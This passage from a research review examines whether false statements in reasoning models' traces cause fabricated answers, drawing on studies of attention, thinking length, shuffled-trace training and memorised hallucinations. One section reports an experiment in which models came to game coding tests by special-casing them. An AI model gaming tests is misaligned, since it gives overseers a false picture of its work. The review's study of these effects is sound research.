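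A direct effect on answers is plausible, because Kong and colleagues found something similar in training. They trained one model on pairs of outputs that shared a trace and differed only in the answer, and another on pairs whose traces differed too. The two models had similar CHAIR_S scores. The first model's training may also have changed its traces, since the same weights produce traces and answers, but it gave most of the benefit without examples of better and worse reasoning.

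### Why attention to the trace isn't proof

Ma and colleagues argue that inventions in the reasoning trace pass to the answer through attention. For each new word, the model assigns weights to earlier positions in the text and image, and takes more information from those with larger weights. When R1-Onevision-7B wrote its answers, less than 0.04 of the weight went to the image, and nearly all the rest of the weight they counted went to the trace.

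This identifies a possible source of the knife but doesn't establish that the model used it. The trace positions contain information from the image, because the model attended to the image while writing them. An answer that draws on the trace may therefore be using information from the image indirectly, including whatever misreading produced the knife.

A large attention weight may also have little effect on the next word. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, found that three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave noticeable weight to a start-of-text marker that contains no information about the question. Some components in the models' early layers also gave most of their weight to the trace simply because it was long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong attention to the trace doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it.

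An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how easily attention can suggest the wrong cause. A model had to simplify an algebraic expression to 6r² − 4r − 24, but it answered 6r² − 4r. Its trace had already given that wrong expression before it falsely stated that "C is 0", where C was the constant term. The false statement may have confirmed the error, but the error began earlier. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the false statement as propagating to the answer, and they used attention to link it to an earlier remark that 0r³ could be ignored.

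*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) changes the text of an image-reasoning trace while keeping its visual elements fixed, then does the reverse, and measures how much the answer changes each time. The models relied mainly on the text. This is causal evidence that the text of such traces affects the answer, although a changed answer isn't necessarily more or less truthful.

### Copying an internal state from one run to another

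Zhang and colleagues tested dependence directly with activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model on two similar questions with different answers and records its internal state at each word. The researcher then reruns one question, replaces the state at a single position with the state recorded there in the other run, and checks whether the answer changes. The text stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the replaced state.

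OpenAI's o1 model wrote 200 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question was "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the second was about a hexagon. Filtering left 59, 67 and 22 pairs for the three models. Each model wrote its own traces. The researchers then gave all the traces the same kind of closing phrase stating the conclusion, and padded them to equal length so that the positions matched.

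Zhang and colleagues measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference between the two answers, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the preference fully matched that of the other run. In the pentagon example, replacing the state at the number in the closing phrase moved the preference by up to about 0.5. If the two original preferences were equally strong, 0.5 would leave the model undecided between 5 and 6. They conclude that such changes can flip answers, but they don't report how often this happened.

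That shift is still substantial, because the question and the rest of the trace still supported the original answer. In the later layers, the effect at the number faded while the effect at the last words before the answer grew. This would be expected if the model uses its middle layers to carry the number forward from the trace.

But the number they altered was the trace's conclusion, not a false claim along the way. In the lighthouse example, that is the equivalent of changing "so it was 1862" rather than the invented county history. The effect was also larger when the closing phrase had the same formatting as the answer, which suggests that part of the effect was copying, much like the copying of stated answers in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

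Researchers could use the same method to track an invented object. They could take two traces about the dinner photo, one that mentions the invented knife and one that mentions a spoon that is in the photo, and align them up to that word. Replacing the state at "knife" with the state at "spoon" would then show whether the knife in the answer depended on that mention or the model would have taken it from the image anyway.

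## Shortening thinking or switching it off

If false claims in a trace cause fabricated answers, a model that writes a shorter trace, or none, should fabricate less. Many models have a setting that limits thinking or turns it off, so researchers can test this on a single checkpoint (one saved version of the weights). Yu and colleagues require such experiments to hold every other setting fixed as well. That is harder, because shortening a trace removes true statements along with false ones and can affect whether the model answers at all.

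### Early answering

The first tests of this kind predate reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a 175-billion-parameter model to work step by step through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, which produced traces averaging four sentences. The researchers cut each trace at every sentence boundary, starting before the first sentence, and asked the model for an immediate answer. They then checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after the full trace.

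The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the set most relevant to fabrication. Averaged over the points where the trace was cut off, roughly 11% of early answers on TruthfulQA differed from the final answer, compared with 44% on AQuA. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 59% without a trace and 63% with one. Many of the wrong answers were therefore probably settled before the trace had much content.

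But the model picked up the misconceptions in training and never learned the lighthouse date. Multiple-choice questions also don't let a model invent a year or decline to answer.

### Longer thinking on factual questions

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without search tools and varied how long they thought. They changed the effort setting on some models and the thinking budget, a target number of tokens, on others. For the rest, they added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES, which often requires combining several facts. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know".

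Longer thinking did little for accuracy in most models. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, they rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

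Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with a result from information theory. Thinking only processes what the weights already contain, so it can't add information about the right answer. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and the weights contain an amount of information I about which is right. Then, counting a declined answer as an error:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

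If a model knows nothing about the lighthouse and 100 different years are equally plausible, it must fail at least 85% of the time, however long it thinks. Blind guessing would fail 99% of the time. Because accuracy is capped, nearly every extra attempt is an extra fabrication. The theorem doesn't explain why a model would make more attempts.

A test on hard-to-find facts fits this account. Without search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy didn't change when it wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. With a search tool, which can supply the missing information, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%.

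### How declining changes the count

A fall in fabrication can mean several things. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions after long thinking and again after short thinking:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long thinking | 30 | 50 | 20 | 63% |
| Short thinking, more cautious about everything | 15 | 25 | 60 | 63% |
| Short thinking, declines only where it had been wrong | 30 | 25 | 45 | 45% |
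| Short thinking, knows more answers | 55 | 25 | 20 | 31% |

Short thinking halves the number of wrong answers in all three cases. In the first case, this happens only because the model declines to answer more often. The number of correct answers also falls by half, so the answers it does give are no more reliable than before.

Zhao and colleagues also compared thinking with no thinking in six models, and published enough to work out the same columns. These are the SimpleQA results, with thinking off and then on:

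| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
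| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash gives more wrong answers and Qwen3-8B gives far fewer, mostly because thinking changes how often each model attempts an answer. If Gemini's attempts had been wrong at the same rate as without thinking, its extra attempts would have raised wrong answers to about 49%, close to the actual 48.1%. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B, which makes fewer attempts with thinking on, gives 32%, compared with an actual 30.0%.

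The last column is an imperfect correction, because a model that attempts more questions probably takes on harder ones. Gemini's steady error rate may therefore hide some improvement on the questions it would have attempted anyway. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 also differed, since only the thinking version included an instruction to use the whole budget.

Whether shortening the thinking raises or lowers fabrication can depend on which two lengths an experimenter compares. GPT-5's rate of wrong answers fell from 24.5% with no thinking to 14.9% at low effort, then rose by about 9 points at high effort, roughly back to the no-thinking rate.

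### Why longer thinking makes some models more willing to answer

Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one effort level but not at another. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. Where wrong answers became less common, the model had usually switched to declining (93.1% of cases for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B).

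These percentages are less striking when a model answers few questions correctly. Suppose that at low effort it gets 6 questions in 100 right, declines 60 and gets 34 wrong. New wrong answers can come only from the 66 questions it got right or declined, and it declined 60 of those (91%). Refusals would therefore account for about 91% of new wrong answers even if right answers and refusals were equally likely to turn into errors.

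These cases should be kept as evidence about trace-carried fabrication, because that explanation predicts switches from declining to answering wrongly. Willingness to answer is a confound only if something other than the false claims in the trace raises it.

More thinking seems to make models answer more often both by giving them room to finish and by producing fabrications that carry into the answer. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes ran out of room before it had recalled anything, and declined. The larger budget let it finish, so it answered more often. Fabrication in the trace looks like the better explanation for gpt-oss-20b's response when asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, the model considered several years and declined. At high effort, it tentatively proposed 2005, then wrote that it recalled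 seeing his name on that year's list, and answered 2005. The correct year is 1993, but the model also claimed in its trace that the fellowships began in 2001, which would rule out the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias and report that wrong answers appear earlier in longer traces, but they measure position as a fraction of the trace. On SimpleQA, the first mention moved from 45.7% of the way through at low effort to 17.2% at high effort, while the average trace grew more than eightfold. At those lengths, the high-effort position is about three times as many words in, so the wrong answer probably appeared later. Most of the high-effort trace does seem to come after the guess. The invented support in that part can't have produced the guess, though it may have led the model to give the guess as an answer instead of declining.

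Zhao and colleagues also sampled up to 15 answers per question and took a majority vote, which uses more computation without lengthening any single trace. Voting reduced wrong answers by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and 5 for o3-mini, two models whose errors had risen with longer thinking. Extra computation therefore doesn't increase fabrication by itself. However, voting favours declining to answer. If five runs answer "I don't know" and the other ten each give a different year, "I don't know" wins the vote.

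The researchers also removed the instruction to decline when unsure. Wrong answers then exceeded 90% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did not fall consistently as thinking got longer. Removing the instruction reduces the influence of the model's willingness to answer, but it also makes the main prediction hard to test, because the model seldom gives the "I don't know" that should replace a fabrication carried over from the trace.

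### Questions the model has no way to answer

Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking can help a model recall facts. This benefit can mask any harm from false claims. One way to remove the benefit is to ask about facts the model could not have learned. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about additions to the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after March 2025. They checked the models' published knowledge cut-offs where they could and found no sign that any model had learned the new pages.

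Thirteen of the models could run with thinking on or off. When they had no access to documents, they admitted not knowing the answer less often with thinking on, by an average of 14 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for eight models, and none showed a significant rise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 45.0% to 6.7%, while Qwen3-8B's barely changed, from 23.0% to 22.2%.

The lost admissions most often became denials that the item existed. A model asked about copper horse armour might reply that the game has no such item. This counts as a fabrication here because the model can't know what the developers added later, but it is milder than inventing the armour's strength. The result for thinking changed when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as a form of declining instead. They hadn't told the models that the game might contain newer items, so some denials may reflect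 an assumption about the date.

The effect of thinking became inconsistent when the models were given documents from the older wiki. Admissions rose from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 83.3% to 65.0% for Gemma 4 31B. The documents didn't contain the answers, but a model could note in its trace that the new item was missing from a list of armour types, which gives it a real reason to decline to answer.

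*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models fabricated more than other models on it, yet gpt-oss-20b fabricated less at medium effort than at low. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the same model's wrong answers rose by 25 points. The two results may differ because recognising an unfamiliar name is easier than recognising that one doesn't know a date, but the model also often hit the token limit before finishing at medium and high effort. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on maths problems, but the model's ability to decline unanswerable ones stayed the same on one set and got worse on another.

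### Right answers that become wrong

Average error rates can hide questions on which thinking does harm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, looked for such questions by running five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with thinking on and off.

| Model | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it |
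|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Wang and colleagues call the right-hand column thinking-induced hallucination. In one example, the model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when thinking was off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the error, because the same weights had produced the right answer.

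Some of these flips must be due to chance, though, since two runs with thinking off would also disagree on some questions. Suppose that for 30% of questions, the model is right half the time in either mode. A quarter of those would go from right to wrong by chance, which is 7.5% of all questions, the same as the figure for Qwen3-8B. Only the difference between the columns, a net gain of about 4 points for that model, avoids this problem. The scoring also counts a declined answer as wrong, so some flips may reflect the model becoming cautious.

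They also noticed that traces which lost a right answer often contained phrases such as "But wait", though traces that gained one may contain them too. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined by hand 80 changes from a right answer to a wrong one, on problems graded by difficulty, and found that in 67.5% of them the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. These traces seem to have led the model away from the answer through misplaced doubt, which needn't involve any invented fact.

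The effect of thinking also depends on the type of question. In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions it could answer by reading the supplied text carefully. On questions about what would happen next, thinking raised the rate from 19.7% to 24.0%. The paper suggests that simulating events gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. That would be trace-carried fabrication, but the comparison doesn't test whether the invented states led to the wrong answers.

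### A false belief that comes before the trace

In all these experiments, researchers have to guess what the model was inclined to answer before it started thinking. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided guessing by training a false belief into the model. They generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false statement as true, and trained the model on these together with ordinary web pages. One set of documents gave the standard temperature for baking a cake as 450°F, when it is 350°F.

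They then varied how long Qwen3-32B thought about six such beliefs by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, asking it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a working day, or forcing an exact number of tokens. Each time, they told the model to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions.

Thinking length made almost no difference up to 1,200 tokens, and after that the model mostly repeated itself. In one trace about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. Once the model had adopted a position in a trace, whether true or false, it rarely changed it.

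Training can be a common cause of a false answer and the false statements in the trace that agree with it. For example, the model makes false statements in favour of 450°F in a long trace, but gives the same answer with little or no thinking. Shortening the trace then removes false statements without making the answer more truthful.

The rising error rates of GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b look different, so a firm false belief is an unlikely explanation for them, but missing knowledge is still possible. A model with no stored date can switch between declining and guessing as the trace grows. Slocum and colleagues' test couldn't have detected such a shift, because they discarded replies that didn't clearly favour either belief. They also averaged over six beliefs, two of them blatantly false, so opposite trends could have cancelled out.

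### What else a shorter trace changes

Even if a model fabricated less when it thought less, and the drop wasn't due to declining to answer, false claims in the trace might not be the cause. A shorter trace gives the model less computation, and the amount of computation can affect answers even when the text is meaningless filler. A shorter trace also leaves less room to recall true facts. GPT-5 got twice as many SimpleQA questions right with thinking on, and a gain that large could hide considerable harm from false claims.

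Cutting a trace short can also remove corrections. In Lu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 corrected or rejected more than half of its false claims before answering, so an early cut may preserve an error the model would have corrected. It may also interrupt sound reasoning. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, its thinking stopped at the new birth year, 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan, although the trace contained no false claim. With 512 tokens, it worked out that the relevant year was 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

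A trace that is cut short may also be an unfamiliar format. Qwen3's non-thinking mode puts an empty trace in the prompt, but a model has probably seen few traces that break off in the middle. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of trying to prevent reasoning altogether. On open-ended maths problems, starting the reply with "The answer is" cut the average accuracy of four models from 84% with thinking off to 33%. On yes/no questions, accuracy fell only from 84% to 75%. Forcing an immediate answer to a factual question could likewise produce errors that the model wouldn't make in its ordinary non-thinking mode.

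Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of replies to open-ended problems. Across the six models that Lei and colleagues tested, only about 5% of replies to yes/no questions contained visible reasoning. Short factual questions may fall in between, so anyone comparing fabrication with thinking on and off needs to check whether the reasoning has moved into the answer.

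## Training on altered traces while the answers stay fixed

Models learn trace habits, so the most direct way to test a habit's effects is to train a model to have it. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same questions and answers and vary only the traces. For example, both copies could learn that the Harrowmere lighthouse opened in 1874, but only one copy's traces would include an invented recollection about the harbour. If that copy later fabricates more answers to new questions, the difference in traces must be responsible. Editing a single run can't show this, because the weights, and therefore the habit, stay the same.

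This design measures the total effect, F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) in the earlier notation, where T stands only for the content of the training traces. Pairing false traces with right answers can also teach a model to ignore its traces, and such a model could write nonsense in them without getting worse answers.

### Solving one maze with another maze's working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used this design with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The model reads the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, and must write a legal path from start to goal, though not necessarily the shortest one.

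The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell it might explore a score:

f = g + h

g is the number of steps taken to reach the cell, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal. For a cell at (1, 3) and a goal at (2, 5), h is 1 + 2 = 3. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest score and adds its open neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. The trace records every cell that A* adds or finishes processing, along with its g and h.

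Because A* has exact rules, a program can check a trace by replaying it. The checker rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, closes a cell that was never on the open list, or produces a different path from the one in the answer. Few other studies have such an objective test of whether a trace is right.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct traces, while others learned from the same mazes and correct paths but with the traces shuffled, so that each maze was paired with the trace for a different maze. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 mazes with traces written in English.

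They tested each model on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first generators produce mazes without loops, while the other two produce caves or scattered walls. The table gives the percentage of legal paths:

| Model and training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
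| From scratch, Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, Wilson | Shuffled | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| From scratch, scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, scattered walls | Shuffled | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
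| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Shuffled | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The models trained from scratch on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, or better. On cave mazes, the model trained on scattered-wall mazes with shuffled traces found a legal path 95.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the one trained on the same kind of maze with correct traces. A repeat with different starting weights gave 87.8% and 66.3%. A bad trace therefore doesn't have to produce a bad answer, even on kinds of maze the model never saw in training.

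The shuffled traces were unrelated to the mazes they accompanied, so they must have helped in some other way. They may have given the model more computation before it answered, as filler did for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or the model may have learned something general about grids from them.

Models trained on correct traces may also have been at a disadvantage because correct traces are harder to write. A correct trace has to be worked out from the given maze, whereas a shuffled trace only has to look like the working for some maze. Across the five tests, 36% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 10% from the one trained on shuffled traces. For scattered walls, the figures were 31% and 4%. Some of the accuracy gap could therefore come from correct traces breaking down midway, rather than from any advantage of irrelevant content.

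### When only some traces are wrong

A model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore them. Reasoning models have a harder task because their traces mix true and false statements.

Valmeekam and colleagues came closer to that situation by shuffling only some of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy on Wilson mazes fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the traces shuffled, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters, then recovered as the share approached 100%. With all of them shuffled, the model matched or beat one trained on correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The result also suggests that false traces do more harm when mixed with correct ones, as they would be if many invented recollections happened to be right.

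They then trained the original models further, rewarding only final answers. For the model trained on mazes with scattered walls and correct traces, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its legal paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The validity of the Wilson model's traces barely changed. Rewarding only answers can therefore make traces less valid, but doesn't always.

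### How far mazes resemble factual questions

The Qwen3-8B results give reason not to generalise from the small models. Training on correct traces beat training on shuffled ones on all five kinds of maze, with the largest gap, 23 points, on depth-first mazes. Shuffled traces were also worse than no traces on every kind except scattered walls, where almost every path failed. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, and point out that training on shuffled traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on paths alone also greatly improved on it, so the improvement doesn't show that false traces are harmless.

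*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which reported the maths model whose traces all belonged to other problems, also found that training on clean traces substantially improved accuracy on problems outside the training range, even though the model trained on them often wrote invalid traces itself. An invalid trace preceded 0.5% of that model's correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23.

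A more basic difference is that factual questions such as the lighthouse one don't contain the information a model needs to recover from a false trace, whereas mazes and the maths problems with planted errors do. The small maze models also had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, no knowledge of the world and no option to decline, so their wrong paths were failures to solve a problem rather than made-up facts.

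### Wrong facts with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, applied the design to questions about a supplied text. Each training trace named the type of question and then quoted the fact needed to answer it. In the altered version, both the type and the fact were wrong, but the final answer was still right.

One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on wrong traces generated an irrelevant reference to his time at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, followed by the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia.

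These are the percentages of correct answers on three sets of questions:

| Question set | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
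| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on wrong traces gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse results in four. The differences ranged from 11 points in favour of wrong traces to 8 points against them, and averaged less than 1 point. These results show no consistent effect in either direction.

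The training may not have changed the traces as much as Bhambri and colleagues intended, though. On CoTemp QA, the small Llama model still cited the right fact 74% of the time after training on wrong facts, compared with 79% after training on correct ones. On MARCO, both models cited the right fact more often after training on wrong facts. Either the models didn't pick up the habit of citing wrong facts or the scoring was lenient. Either way, similar accuracy is weak evidence that the habit is harmless.

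### Whether later training removes the damage

Developers often train a model to imitate traces before reinforcement learning, so a habit learned from imitation may not last. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, using a one-billion-parameter model and grade-school maths problems. They put an error into one equation of a worked solution and carried it through the remaining steps. In different training sets, they paired a wrong trace with a wrong answer, a wrong trace with the right answer, or a right trace with a wrong answer. They also varied the type of error, its position and the share of corrupted examples. In total, they used 360 corrupted sets and one clean one.

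After imitation training alone, the average share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. Of the three pairings of traces and answers, wrong traces with right answers did the least damage, and right traces with wrong answers did the most. Replacing a number with a random one, which Misra and colleagues call a hallucination error, lowered accuracy more slowly than the other types of error.

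Outcome-graded training on clean problems then brought accuracy back to about 60% on average, whatever the model had imitated. Even from the worst corrupted start, final accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than from the clean one. Starting with eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to 69.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the full set of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues infer that imitation mainly teaches the format of a trace, and that reinforcement learning then teaches the reasoning.

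That recovery depends on the bad habit lowering the reward. A miscalculation usually does, but an invented memory in the trace doesn't if the answer is right. Reinforcement learning can also help a model learn to solve sums by trial and error, but no amount of practice on other questions would teach it when the lighthouse opened. Misra and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results don't show whether the traces also became correct.

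Ordinary training can improve answers while making traces worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a model before and after it learned medical reasoning from another model's traces. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of judged steps that were wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that training on incorrect maths solutions gave most of the benefit of training on correct ones. Because the final answers differed as well as the traces, that comparison can't isolate the effect of false reasoning.

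### Honest answers, worse behaviour

Those studies mostly measure whether bad traces make a model less accurate. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a coding experiment by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a habit that was harmless in training can cause misbehaviour later. The misbehaviour was gaming tests by writing code that handles a particular test as a special case instead of solving the problem properly.

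They had GPT-4o mini solve problems under a prompt that encouraged this and kept only the solutions that didn't do it. They checked many of the 146 remaining examples by hand and removed two or three that an automated judge had missed. About half of the traces still mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. They then trained models on these traces and the honest solutions, leaving out the original prompt.

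GPT-4o gamed tests more often after this training, although every solution it had imitated was honest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which started with high rates, gamed them less often. But every model had a higher rate than after training that kept the original prompt.

The traces are a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because the solutions might also carry subtle signs of the prompt that produced them. Training on the solutions alone, or with the traces rewritten, would test this, and the researchers agreed with a commenter that both experiments would be valuable. The experiment also concerns gaming tests, which is a different failure from inventing facts.

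### False side remarks that become remembered facts

The closest test of invented facts is in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026), which studies a different route from trace to answer. Suppose a model correctly dates the lighthouse to 1874, but its trace includes the false claim that the harbour opened in 1859. The reward reinforces the whole output, including the false claim. When a user later asks about the harbour, the model may answer 1859 because it learned that date from its own output during training, even if the date doesn't appear in its new trace.

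Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with outcome grading on 3,609 questions from each of two sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, while QuALITY covers stories and articles that the models had studied beforehand and couldn't consult when answering. The models wrote eight outputs per question. GPT-4.1 mini extracted false statements from the outputs with correct answers, checking them against the source text or the web. It then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with that statement and three plausible alternatives as the options.

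The researchers gave these questions to saved checkpoints of each model and calculated a memorisation score:

memorisation = average recall at later checkpoints − recall at the last checkpoint before the update

Recall is the share of questions on which the model chose the false statement. It rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for false statements in rewarded outputs, but by only 0.17 points for false statements about questions the models never trained on.

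Retracting a false statement made no real difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points for any model. A phrase such as "Wait, no" may keep an error out of the current answer while training still reinforces that error.

Memorisation was generally strongest on hard questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the way the algorithm calculates advantages could explain this. If a share p of the outputs for a question are correct, and the rest all get the same lower reward, each correct output has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). This is about 2.6 when one of eight outputs is correct, and about 0.4 when seven are. Training therefore reinforces a false remark in a correct output much more strongly when correct outputs are rare.

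The models also rejected the false statements less often. When "None of the above" replaced one of the alternatives, they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often, on average, after training had rewarded the false statement. For held-out statements, that rate showed no consistent change. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA items, 39 happened to include the true answer among the original options. On those items, choices of the true answer fell from 27 to 15, and choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14.

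This is good evidence that the effect of a false trace can outlast the run that produced it, but the control group does not rule out another cause. The models had trained on the questions behind one group of statements but not on those behind the other. Practising a question about Harrowmere might lead a model to favour any familiar claim about the town, even if the reward had not reinforced that exact claim. The fixed-answer design would address this by training a second copy of the model on the same questions and correct answers, with the false remarks removed from the traces.

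Multiple-choice results are also weak evidence of how often a model would state the falsehood when it isn't listed as an option. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, and also measured how likely each model was to generate the false statement after seeing the original question. That likelihood rose sharply after the update and stayed higher. But this measures how likely a model is to repeat a false statement on a question used in training, not whether it fabricates an answer to a new one.

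None of these experiments counted fabricated facts in freely written answers after training on false but harmless recollections. To count them, researchers would need to ask both copies of the model new questions, let them decline to answer, and score questions about the invented details separately from questions on unrelated subjects. A rise in fabrication only on questions about the invented details would mean that the model had memorised particular falsehoods, while a rise on unrelated subjects would suggest that it had learned a general habit of inventing facts.

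## Penalising false reasoning sentences during training

The reward covered the whole output, including anything false in it, so the false remarks that Atmakuru and Goyal tracked became easier for models to recall. Developers can change this by scoring the sentences of a trace as well as its answer. If false sentences cause fabricated answers, training a model to avoid false sentences should make its answers more reliable, and in some experiments it has. In others, training on the answer alone improved the answers while the traces got worse. Every sentence penalty so far has also changed something besides the number of false sentences.

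### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of these experiments modify group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, which depends on how the output's reward compares with the average reward in its group.

With answer-only reward, the update makes every token in the right outputs more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, within limits. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A is its advantage, the algorithm tries to maximise:

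min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

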